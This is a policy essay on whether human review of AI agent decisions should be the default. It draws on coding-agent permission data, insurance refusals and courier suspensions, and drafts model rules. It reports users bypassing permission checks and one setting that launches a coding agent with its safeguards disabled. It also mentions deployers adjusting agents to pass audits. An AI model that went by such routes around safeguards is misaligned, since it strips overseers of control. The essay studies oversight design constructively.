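### How users of coding agents left review by default

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users to approve most actions unless they changed the setting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that among people who had used the product fewer than 50 times, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approval, where the user approves nothing by hand. By the 750th session, the figure was over 40%.

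Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. Users with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of *turns* (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Anthropic interprets the two trends as users switching from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses instead that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the numbers, since the rate nearly doubled but more than 90% of turns still ran without interruption.

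An interruption is a form of review on objection, because the action goes ahead unless the user notices and objects in time. Interrupting works best on long tasks that go wrong slowly. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and a user who looks up after a minute can't stop a deletion that has already happened. Many interruptions also had little to do with preventing harm. The most common reason, at 32%, was to add missing technical context or corrections, but 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% from users who had enough help to continue alone.

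The study can't show that individual users became more permissive. It covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted to give the agent more autonomy from the start. Anthropic also notes that its default pushed new users towards approving each action, so part of the rise could be people gradually adjusting the product to suit them.

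A drop in human interventions doesn't always mean that supervision has become worse. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less correction.

Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one standing permission, a rule that lets shell commands of a certain kind run without a permission prompt. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week. 62% of users had bypassed permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed.

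A standing permission can be a harmless and sensible way to tailor the default, for example by letting the agent run a project's tests without asking. But Anthropic reports that 5% of users allowed any shell command, and that another 43% had rules for programs such as Python, which can do almost anything the user can do. It doesn't make clear whether those are shares of all active users or only of those with standing permissions, so either about 48% or about 24% of active users had very broad permissions. Even at the lower figure, a large minority had switched off most of their protection, and some may not have realised that a rule for Python did this.

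OpenAI found the same habit among its own employees, who presumably understand coding agents better than most people. Trębacz and colleagues detected "a sizable minority" of users in the company's internal traffic who let Codex run every command beginning with the word "python" outside its sandbox, though they give no percentage. One employee's settings always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its safeguards turned off. Other users switched to Full Access mode, where the sandbox blocks nothing.

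Simple arithmetic explains much of this. A user saves time by leaving the default if:

number of future prompts × time per prompt > time needed to change the setting

If each prompt takes ten seconds and changing the setting takes five minutes, switching saves time after 30 prompts. According to Anthropic, developers may face dozens or hundreds of these prompts every day. Users also have little reason to put off switching, because the relief is immediate and any damage is uncertain and in the future. A "don't ask again" button makes switching even easier, since it takes one click instead of five minutes and appears when the user is annoyed.

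### How the default itself changed

When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, it was off by default in the desktop app, and developers on the command line had to enable it with a special command before they could select it. In an engineering post that month, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of prompts, and it described "approval fatigue" under the existing default. By August, the reported approval rate was 97%.

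Developers can also change what happens when a user does nothing. According to Alders (2026), on 1 July Anthropic released a version of *Claude Code* that let the agent continue if a user hadn't answered its request for direction within about 60 seconds. Previously, the agent would have waited for an answer. The new behaviour applied even to users who had never changed a setting.

Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that the larger change came on 14 August, when new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans began starting in auto mode unless the user chose otherwise. Enterprise customers and people who reached Claude Code through cloud providers still had to opt in at first. By 28 September, Aleinikov (2026), in *Claude Code Modes Compared*, described auto mode as the default from version 2.1.283. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* confirms that, from that version, terminal and VS Code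 sessions start in auto mode on every plan, unless other settings change the starting mode. Manual mode is still available, and the settings file still calls it "default".

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that the following week auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same three plans. It promised to email enterprise customers' administrators before changing their organisations' default. The company's case for auto mode was that it had stopped more dangerous commands than people did, but the data came only from Claude Code. People use the other apps for different work, where the agent could make quite different mistakes and users could be much better or worse at spotting them.

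Anthropic's announcement and documentation don't give the number of users who switched back to manual approval. A low number would be weak evidence that people prefer auto mode, because every reason people tend to keep a default now favours it. It is already on, the developer recommends it, and keeping it involves few interruptions. Anthropic also stopped charging users on its individual and team plans for the classifier's extra computing, which removed a small reason to switch back. Users' earlier move away from manual approval is better evidence of what they wanted, because they had to act to change the setting, although clicking "don't ask again" takes little thought.

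The change removed a human check for users who had read every prompt carefully, but it added one for users with a broad standing permission for Python, because auto mode suspends such permissions while it is running. People who normally bypassed all checks would gain the most protection, but the new default missed some of them because Anthropic didn't move people who had already chosen a different default. Those people might see one prompt asking whether they wanted to switch, and people whose default was pinned saw no change.

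Anthropic's decision differs somewhat from the cases that worried Willis, because no regulator had set the old default, and Anthropic announced the change and published its reasons. But the company does benefit from longer uninterrupted tasks, and it can prompt its users whenever they open the product. If a regulator required manual approval only as a default, a developer in this position could probably persuade most users to opt out within weeks, and the rule would then have little effect beyond the extra clicks.

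### Testing the asymmetry

The evidence suggests that review by default declines over time while review on objection persists. Review by default repeatedly interrupts the person supervising the agent, who can end the interruptions with one change. Under review on objection, a person affected by the agent's decisions doesn't have to do anything until a decision goes against them. Each objection then takes effort, and winning changes only that case.

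People object less often than the cost of objecting can explain. In the refusal example, an objection cost the patient $50 and could recover $2,000, so it was worth making if the chance of success was above 2.5%. Most appeals in Medicare Advantage succeeded, yet people appealed only about one denial in nine. Some of those who didn't appeal had no case, but inertia and discouragement probably still add a good deal to the ordinary burden of filling in a form and making a phone call.

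The asymmetry has exceptions, though, and most of them depend on who can change the setting. If an insurer's doctors can't switch review off, it will stay in place but may become a formality, as it apparently did at Cigna. An audit of the settings would find nothing wrong. Designers therefore need to predict two things, whether cases will still reach a reviewer and whether the reviewer will still examine them:

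share of errors stopped = share of errors that still reach a reviewer × catch rate

Suppose a careful human review catches 60% of errors, but the people it interrupts disable it for 70% of cases. If errors are spread evenly across cases, it stops 18% of them. An automated reviewer that catches 40%, but that people disable for 5% of cases, stops 38%. This is a reason to choose a weaker check if people will leave it on. According to Anthropic, the software company Gusto made a similar choice, adopting auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks altogether.

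Review by default may remain the cheaper choice even if reviewers skip some cases. In the refusal example, a refusal cost an average of $190 with the better reviewer, $357.60 with review on objection, and $400 with neither review nor objection. If reviewers skipped refusals at random and patients could not object to the skipped ones, review by default would still be cheaper as long as at least a fifth of refusals got a proper review. The margin would be much smaller if reviewers mainly skipped the long and complicated files, where errors are probably more common. With the worse reviewer, review by default would not be cheaper at any level of compliance.

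Whoever controls the setting can also enforce either default. Garner Health set auto mode as the default for all 550 of its employees through its managed settings, and an administrator could instead require manual approval. A few prompts in Claude Code are nearly as hard to avoid. Claude Code almost always asks before it deletes certain critical folders, and no standing permission can approve the deletion, although users who bypass all other checks can turn this prompt off too. Users probably tolerate these prompts better than others because they are rare and obviously important.

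People are less likely to keep a default of review on objection when one objection covers all future decisions. Americans have put more than 200 million phone numbers on the National Do Not Call Registry, a list of numbers telemarketers are not supposed to call. Companies may call by default, and so many people opted out because one short form covers years of calls. If patients could ask once for a person to review every future refusal, many more might do so than appeal now. Some would probably have no problem with their current claims, so the deployer would have to pay for more reviews of correct decisions.

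Making each objection easy may achieve less. TikTok had a short complaint form, but its objection rate wasn't far above Medicare Advantage's, though this may be partly because less was at stake in TikTok's decisions.

The table gives rough predictions for several defaults. It assumes that no administrator or law has fixed the setting.

| Default | What keeping it involves | What leaving it involves | Who wants people to leave | Likely result |
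|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic pension enrolment | Slightly lower pay | One form | Usually nobody | Most people keep it |
| No overdraft fees without consent | An occasional declined payment | One tick | The bank | Many heavy users leave |
| Manual approval of an agent's commands | Dozens of prompts a day | One click or keystroke | The user, and often the developer | Many users leave |
| Automated review of an agent's commands | An occasional blocked action | One keystroke | Users whose work it blocks | Most users probably keep it |
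| Clinician review of every refusal | Staff time on every case | A decision by the insurer | The insurer | The insurer drops or hollows it out |
| Review only if the patient objects | Nothing until a refusal | An appeal for each refusal | The patient | It stays in place |

The courier with a suspended account is in much the same position as the patient. A platform that reviews suspensions voluntarily can stop when the reviews become expensive, without asking any courier. A courier who gets a review only by objecting can't choose a different arrangement, and may be trying to earn money elsewhere while the complaint is pending. For outsiders like these, predicting whether a default will last mostly means predicting what the deployer will do, and the studies of pension savers provide very little evidence about that.

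### Measuring how well a default holds

A deployer that can run a trial doesn't have to rely on predictions. It could randomly assign half of its new users to start with human review on and half with it off, leave everyone free to change the setting, and compare the groups after three months. Suppose 60% of the first group still have review on, while 15% of the second group have turned it on. The starting setting then accounts for a difference of 45 percentage points. If 30% of both groups have review on, the default had no lasting effect, and users have ended up with the setting they wanted or the one the software pushed them towards.

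The deployer should record standing permissions as well as the main setting, because a Claude Code user who had broadly pre-approved Python was still nominally in manual mode. A more useful measure is the share of risky actions that a person saw before they took effect. The deployer should calculate this share separately for high-stakes users, such as those who work on live databases, because the overdraft customers who gave up their protection were often the ones who needed it most.

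Three months may also be too short. The pension results looked much weaker once researchers followed people through job changes and withdrawals, and an agent's users will encounter new models, new projects and new prompts to reconsider. Anthropic took less than five months to turn auto mode from an opt-in preview into the default for many users. A deployer that measured in June 2026 whether users were keeping manual approval would have had to start again in August.

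## Assigning the burden and writing the rule

The choice between review on objection and review by default determines whether the affected party or the deployer, respectively, has the burden of acting. Four questions help decide who should have it: who is likely to know about an error, who can act most easily, who gains if nobody acts, and who bears the loss.

### Choosing who has to act

The question about cost comes from accident law. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. Losses should therefore usually fall on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that could have prevented them at the lowest cost. If a $100 guard on a machine prevents the same injuries as $1,000 of training for its users, the manufacturer should pay for the injuries, which gives it a reason to fit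 the guard.

The relevant measure for human review is the cost per error corrected. In the refusal example, this cost was nearly the same for the better reviewer and for objections, but objections left far more errors uncorrected. A party that could act cheaply but usually doesn't is a poor choice to carry the burden.

| | Coding command | Refused treatment | Suspended account |
|---|---|---|---|
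| Who is likely to know of an error | The user, if the prompt is clear | The doctor, if the insurer gives its reasons | The courier, if the platform shows its evidence |
| Who can act most cheaply | An automated reviewer, then the user | The insurer or the doctor's office | The platform, once it has heard from the courier |
| Who gains if nobody acts | The user, who saves time | The insurer | The platform, which saves the cost of a review |
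| Who bears the loss | The user or the owner of a shared system | The patient | The courier, or customers if a true complaint goes unanswered |

In the insurance and courier cases, no single party is the answer to all four questions. A designer can still give the duty to a party that would otherwise gain from inaction, as long as the rule makes that party worse off when it fails to act. For example, an insurer that has to approve every request it doesn't review in time will probably hire enough reviewers.

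When the platform and the courier hold different facts, the designer can split the burden of proof. The courier first answers the platform's evidence, and the platform then has to justify its decision. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) argues that the operator of an AI system should have to prove that a contested decision was fair and followed the relevant norms. Under this rule, a courier who says that a customer wasn't at home would not need to prove it, and would keep the account if neither side had any evidence.

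A party also needs the power to act. Reid and colleagues point out that the available controls, and who can use them, depend on who governs the agents. A company can stop its own purchasing agent, but it may not be able to cancel an order that a supplier's agent has already accepted. In that case, the company would control only a check made before the order is placed.

### Making a default harder to leave

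Ayres (2012), in *Regulating Opt-Out*, notes that legal scholars had spent decades studying which defaults to choose and had largely neglected how people should be able to leave them. The altering rule, which sets how people leave a default, should normally make leaving easy. Ayres describes two reasons to make it harder. An *error-reducing* rule makes sure that people who leave understand what they are giving up. An *impeding* rule discourages even people who understand this, because leaving would harm them or someone else.

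A step meant to reduce errors has to prevent enough mistakes to justify the trouble it causes. Suppose 650 users turn off human approval for changes to a live database, 100 of them by mistake. Switching with one click costs each user 10 cents' worth of time, while a short quiz would cost $5' worth. The quiz prevents 60 of the mistakes, which would have cost $500 each, but it also deters 20 users who had good reason to switch, at a loss of $100 each.

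| | Change in cost |
|---|---|
| Time spent leaving the default (570 × $5 instead of 650 × $0.10) | +$2,785 |
| Mistakes prevented (60 × $500) | –$30,000 |
| Useful changes prevented (20 × $100) | +$2,000 |
| Total | –$25,215 |

The quiz is worth having here, because a warning that everyone clicks through would only add to the user's burden. Ayres reports that the US Army's travel-safety website measures how long soldiers keep its risk information open, and makes them wait if they acknowledge it too quickly. Tests can work better than timed warnings, but only if people can fail them. Borrowers could pass a US government test on student loans by answering "true" or "all of the above" to every question. A coding agent could instead list the user's own folders and databases and ask which ones it would be able to delete without permission.

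Another option is to make mistakes reversible. A coding agent that copies files before deleting them may not need to ask for approval. This works less well when the person has to notice the mistake and act on it. US consumers have three days to cancel some purchases made away from a shop, but Ayres notes that people rarely use such rights.

Ayres illustrates impeding rules with 100 pairs of parties who would all like to leave a default. Eighty pairs would gain $5 each and twenty would gain $100 each, but every pair that leaves harms outsiders by $25. If leaving is free, everyone leaves, and society is $100 worse off. If nobody can leave, nothing changes. If leaving costs each pair $5.01, only the twenty pairs with large gains leave, and society is $1,399.80 better off.

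A fee for turning off human review would not work as well, because it would let through the deployers that save the most money by doing so. An insurer with a poor agent and millions of refusals would readily pay. The deployer should therefore have to pass an accuracy test and pay for it. Ayres also warns that complicated procedures can stop the wrong people, since the company that drafts a contract will learn the procedure but its customers won't. If no obstacle can stop harmful opt-outs while allowing harmless ones, a mandatory rule may be better.

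The altering rule should also specify whose agreement is needed. Some US states let one participant in a phone call record it, while others require everyone's consent. Likewise, a coding agent's user should be able to turn off review for their own files, but should need the owner's agreement to do so for a shared database. A "don't ask again" button deserves particular care, because it approves the current command and also changes the procedure for every later one.

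### The clauses a rule needs

*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues that Americans should have an individual right to contest AI decisions, in addition to regulation of the systems themselves. It classifies such rights in two ways. The first is by how much is decided in advance. A *contestation rule* sets details such as notice, deadlines and the form of a complaint, while a *contestation standard* mostly leaves them to whoever applies it. The second is by whether the right is purely procedural or also includes *substantive* grounds on which a person is entitled to win.

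The US Fair Credit Billing Act sets precise deadlines. A cardholder has 60 days to dispute an error on a statement, and the card issuer must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. The cardholder can withhold the disputed amount in the meantime. The GDPR leaves much more of the dispute procedure open.

Detailed rules seem better for an agent's decisions because the deployer would otherwise fill the gaps itself. The rule should also state that a person wins if the record was wrong, the deployer misapplied its criteria, or a missing fact changes the result. Without these grounds, a reviewer could meet every deadline and still uphold every refusal.

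The first clauses should state which decisions the rule covers and what triggers a review. Broad coverage is safer when a deployer could avoid the rule by relabelling a decision, for example by asking for more documents instead of refusing a request. A trigger should depend on facts the software can check, such as the amount of a payment or the type of command.

The next clause covers notice and reasons. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* calls notice a prerequisite for contesting a decision, and recommends notice that people can understand and act on. Thornhill's comment on Colorado's draft rules, published by Contestability, distinguishes the factors behind a system's output from the organisation's reasons for acting on it. Suppose three late deliveries gave a courier a risk score of 82, and the platform suspends anyone above 80. The courier needs to know both facts. Thornhill also separates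 correcting data from questioning what someone inferred from it. The delivery records may be accurate, but the courier could still dispute the inference if the deliveries were late because the police had closed a road.

The affected party should be able to choose someone to object for them, such as a doctor, relative or union official. This costs little and helps people who are ill, busy or afraid. The representative's interests may differ from theirs, so the affected party should receive a copy of anything the representative agrees to.

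The rule should also name the reviewer or at least identify a responsible post. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes how ration shops in India denied people food through Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. No identifiable person was effectively responsible for the denials. Naming a reviewer gives the affected party someone to hold responsible, although it shouldn't release the deployer from liability.

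Deployers should normally pay for reviews, since they choose the agent, set its criteria and save on labour. The waiver clause should require a deployer that wants to stop reviewing to produce evidence about its agent's errors. It should allow affected parties to waive only their own protection, and only once they know what decision they are accepting.

### What silence means

A rule that doesn't cover missed deadlines still has a default, because something will happen when a deadline passes. That default is often whatever the software's developer found convenient.

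| Who doesn't act | What may happen if the rule doesn't cover it | A better default |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer sends no notice | The time for objecting runs out | The time starts only when the notice arrives |
| The deployer gives no reasons | The decision stands | The decision has no effect |
| The affected party doesn't object | The decision stands and nobody looks at it again | The decision stands, but auditors can still select it |
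| The reviewer doesn't answer | The agent waits forever or goes ahead | A stated outcome follows after a stated time |
| The auditor doesn't report | The deployer's exemption continues | Review by default returns |
| Nobody renews a waiver | The waiver continues | The waiver ends |

When a reviewer doesn't answer, the agent can *stop* by abandoning the action, *hold* it while doing other work, or *proceed*. Holding is usually best when the action is hard to reverse and waiting does little harm. Proceeding is reasonable when waiting is harmful and someone can easily undo the action. If both waiting and proceeding could cause serious harm, no timeout rule is satisfactory, and the deployer needs a reviewer on call.

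The outcome should also put pressure on whoever could have prevented the silence. Kaminski and Urban also study an example from US copyright law. When a platform removes a post after a copyright complaint, the person who posted it can send a counter-notice. To keep its protection from liability, the platform must then generally restore the post within 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant goes to court, so the complainant can no longer keep the post offline by doing nothing.

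### A rule for the coding command

1. An automated reviewer checks every command before it runs, except commands that only read files or edit them inside the project folder.
2. A person must also approve any command that could change a live system, delete shared data or publish material outside the organisation. The user approves commands that affect only the user's property. The owner of the affected system approves the rest.
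3. The prompt lists what the command would change, states whether a backup exists, and asks whether the user intended that result.
4. If nobody answers, the command doesn't run. The agent continues with work that doesn't depend on it and shows the user a list of waiting commands.
5. Users may waive clause 2 for their own files by naming a folder. Owners may waive it for a shared system after a test shows that they can restore the system within an hour. Each waiver ends after 30 days. No waiver may cover a program that can run arbitrary code, such as Python.
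6. Anyone whose data the agent damages may report it. The deployer must suspend the relevant waiver the same day, investigate within a week, and pay to restore the data. If it misses that deadline, the waiver ends.

The automated reviewer is the cheapest cost avoider for most commands, and people are unlikely to turn it off. Requests for personal approval should be rare enough for users to read them. Suppose one command in a thousand is dangerous, and the automated reviewer misses 11% of the dangerous ones. A careful $5 check that catches 60% of those missed commands is worth its cost if the command could do at least about $76,000 of damage. That would justify the check for many live databases but not for a temporary folder.

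Clause 4 could stall an overnight job. The user can reduce this risk by identifying risky steps in the agent's plan before leaving. Letting the agent continue after a minute without a reply would save more time, but it would treat the user's absence as approval of the actions that the automated reviewer can't safely approve alone.

### A rule for the refused treatment

1. The agent may approve any request immediately. A clinician must review every proposed refusal or partial refusal before it takes effect. A request for more documents that stays open for 14 days counts as a proposed refusal.
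2. The clinician opens the patient's records and writes down an answer before seeing the agent's recommendation.
3. The clinician decides within two working days, or 24 hours if the doctor marks the request as urgent. If the clinician misses the deadline, the insurer must approve the request.
4. A refusal names the criterion, the fact that failed it and any document that could change the result. The insurer sends it to the patient and the doctor.
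5. The patient, or anyone the patient chooses, may object within 180 days by replying to the message. A different clinician answers within seven days, or 24 hours if the case is urgent. If that clinician doesn't answer, the insurer approves the request. If the clinician upholds the refusal, the case goes automatically to an outside reviewer.
6. The insurer pays for every review. Patients can't waive these rights in their insurance contract.
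7. The regulator may release a category of non-urgent treatment from clauses 1 to 3. An auditor whom the regulator chooses must first examine 1,000 randomly selected proposed refusals, find no more than 15 wrong, and publish the results. Clauses 4 to 6 still apply.
8. The auditor repeats the exercise every quarter, using refusals that have taken effect. Review by default returns within seven days if the auditor finds 28 or more errors in 1,000 cases, or more than 10 in a separate sample of 200 from any group the regulator selects. It also returns if the insurer changes the model or its criteria, or if the audit is late.
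9. If the insurer refuses a request without a review that these clauses require, the refusal counts as an approval.

Clause 7 makes routine review a penalty default, which the insurer can escape only by revealing how accurate its agent is. The clause's numbers come from the refusal example, where an objection process is already in place and the clinician catches 60% of errors. Under those conditions, reviewing every refusal is worth its cost if more than about 2.8% of refusals are wrong. Fifteen errors in 1,000 cases give an estimated error rate of 1.5%, with a margin of about 0.75 percentage points, so even the top of the range is below 2.8%.

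Clause 8 brings review back when the estimate itself reaches 2.8%. The gap between 15 and 28 errors keeps an insurer from repeatedly losing and regaining its exemption by chance. If the true error rate stayed at 1.5%, an audit would have less than a 1% chance of finding at least 28 errors. If the rate rose to 4%, the chance of finding that many would be about 98%.

Most insurers would probably have to improve before they qualified. At the 13.3% error rate that federal investigators found in the 2019 denials, an auditor would expect to find 133 errors in 1,000 cases. An insurer that did qualify could still save a lot of money. If a careful audit costs $150 a case, auditing 1,000 cases each quarter would cost $150,000, compared with $900,000 for reviewing 30,000 refusals. For a category with fewer than 5,000 refusals a quarter, the audit would cost more than the reviews.

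The release should not extend to treatments where a wrong refusal does much more harm. If an error costs the patient $20,000 instead of $2,000, the break-even error rate falls to about 0.28%. An auditor who found no errors in 1,000 cases could rule out only rates above roughly 0.3%, which is not quite enough to show that the error rate is below break-even. An insurer also cannot use clause 7 where the law requires a clinician to make the refusal, as California's does for many plans.

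When a request is approved because a clinician was late, the insurer will sometimes pay for unnecessary treatment. The insurer bears that cost because it decides how many clinicians to hire. Clause 9 is what Ayres calls an *altering penalty*, a sanction for opting out of a default in the wrong way. Ayres gives the example of an imagined law that bars lenders from charging any interest if they fail to state clearly a rate above the default.

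### A rule for the suspended account

1. The agent may flag an account, but only a named employee may restrict, suspend or close it.
2. The platform gives the courier 14 days' notice, with the complaint, the records and the policy it relies on. It may conceal a customer's identity for safety.
3. The courier, or a representative the courier chooses, may answer by message or phone. If nobody answers, the employee still has to examine the evidence.
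4. If the employee doesn't decide by the end of the notice period, the account stays open and the platform needs new evidence to start again.
5. An employee may suspend an account without notice after a credible report of violence, sexual misconduct or drunk driving. From the third day, the platform pays the courier's average daily earnings until a second employee decides the case.
6. After any suspension, the courier may ask for another review at any time within 90 days. A different employee answers within 14 days. If nobody answers, the account reopens, except in cases under clause 5, where the platform resumes the payments instead.
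7. The platform pays for the reviews. Couriers can't waive them in advance, but may ask for an earlier decision after receiving notice.

This rule requires human review before a suspension because a suspended courier loses income every day. The review includes the courier's version of events because the platform's records may be incomplete. The rule also fits the EU's requirement that a human make such decisions.

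The notice period lets some dishonest couriers keep working. Suppose a dishonest courier steals $20 of food a day, while an honest one would lose $150 a day from a wrongful suspension. Over 14 days, the notice period costs $280 for each true complaint and saves $2,100 for each false one, so it is worthwhile unless true complaints outnumber false ones by more than 7.5 to one. A platform with evidence that a type of complaint is that reliable could ask the regulator for a shorter period.

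Violence cases need a different timeout, because reopening the account could endanger a customer. Under clause 5, the platform pays for its delay instead of reopening the account. For a courier who earns $150 a day, a decision that took ten days would cost the platform $1,200, far more than a prompt review would.

This rule does not include audited release because incomplete records and unanswered calls would make a published error rate less trustworthy here than for treatments with clear medical criteria.

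### Objections to the rules

Review by default can delay people who would have won anyway, but the insurance rule avoids most of this delay by letting the agent approve requests immediately. Patients whom the agent wrongly proposes to refuse wait two days for a clinician, which is probably quicker than receiving a refusal and appealing. The wait hurts patients whose refusals are correct, since they could have started looking for another treatment sooner. To reduce this harm, the insurer could show the doctor the proposed refusal at once and let the patient accept it.

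Making objections easy also encourages people to object when they have no case. In the refusal example, suppose letting patients object with a one-line reply raised the objection rate from 5% to 50% among those rightly refused, and from 15% to 50% among those wrongly refused. The extra objections would cost about $34 per refusal but recover $112 of lost health, so the insurer could afford many weak objections.

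The problem is worse when people benefit from objecting even if they lose. For example, a dishonest courier could file one objection after another if each kept the account open. The courier rule therefore delays a suspension only until the first decision, and a platform could also require new facts before considering the same complaint a third time. Penalizing people who lose would deter some of these objections, but it would also frighten people with good cases.

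Deployers could also game the error rates they disclose. An insurer might define errors narrowly, seek release only for the easiest treatments, or adjust its agent to suit the cases it expects the auditor to choose. The regulator should therefore define an error, choose the auditor and draw the sample. Chatrath and colleagues propose a further useful precaution for testing agents. They choose an oversight policy using one set of cases, freeze it, and then test it on different cases. They approve no policy if none reaches the required reliability.

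These precautions won't catch everything. For example, an insurer could discourage doctors from submitting difficult requests. The regulator should publish the number of requests, approvals and refusals alongside the error rate, because a sudden fall in requests would be a reason to investigate.

Waivers raise a different problem, because few people read standard terms. Ayres observes that a mortgage borrower who must initial fifty places may rush through them. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) argues that nobody should induce vulnerable people to give up basic rights, even if they would be better off by a utilitarian calculation. A defender of waivers could reply that some patients would prefer a cheaper plan without human review, and that banning such plans overrides their choice.

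That reply would be stronger if patients knew how often the agent was wrong and how ill they were going to be. As Ben-Shahar argues, a stronger party can also write an unwelcome default out of the contract, so allowing advance waivers would probably remove the protection for nearly everyone. The rules above let people waive a review once they have seen the decision. By then they know what they are losing, and the deployer can't collect thousands of waivers with one contract clause.

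### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green (2021) makes a more fundamental objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green examined 41 policies and found that they relied on people to oversee algorithms, which most of the evidence suggests people can't do reliably. People defer to bad advice, override good advice, and may trust an algorithm more when it comes with an explanation, even a meaningless one. None of the policies that called for "meaningful" oversight defined it.

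Green argues that such policies can do harm as well as fail to help, because they reassure the public that a flawed system is safe and shift blame from the leaders who bought it to the staff who use it. After a false facial-recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed "a horrible investigation". The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Under a badly written review rule, an insurer could similarly blame a clinician who had a few seconds to check each refusal.

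Green would replace this reliance on individual reviewers with *institutional oversight*. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all, show by experiment that people could oversee it, and get public approval. The agency would then have to monitor how staff used it.

The insurance rule could adopt much of this. It could require the insurer to measure its clinicians' catch rate with planted errors at their normal workload, and to publish the result before the agent starts work. Clause 2, which has clinicians answer first, already uses a technique that Green considers promising. Green's framework also gives some support to the release in clause 7, because Green thinks too much human involvement could make decisions worse when they need little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy.

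Much of Green's evidence, however, concerns people who make decisions with an algorithm's advice, whereas an objection can bring the reviewer a new fact. The child-protection trial, published later, also found that caseworkers with an algorithm did better than those without one. But Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* warns that adding human review even to a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. A designer therefore can't assume that reviewers will help, and has to measure both the errors they catch and the correct decisions they reverse.

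Reviewers need self-control and suitable intentions as well as authority and information, according to earlier research cited in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025). The Cigna doctors had the authority to approve claims but reportedly didn't open the files. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends matching the type of oversight to the stakes, with people deciding each case that exceeds a certain value or affects vulnerable people.

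Green's argument is hardest to answer when the system's purpose or criteria are unjust. If an insurer's criteria wrongly exclude a treatment, even a reviewer who applies them without error will deny it, and the high catch rate may make the insurer look fair. Kaminski and Urban's substantive grounds would help if they let patients challenge the criteria. Otherwise, a regulator has to examine the criteria before anyone automates them, and should be willing to forbid the system. The regulator should also be willing to forbid it if the deployer can't show that its reviewers catch errors at their planned workload. The agent could still approve requests, but clinicians should decide the rest without its recommendation.
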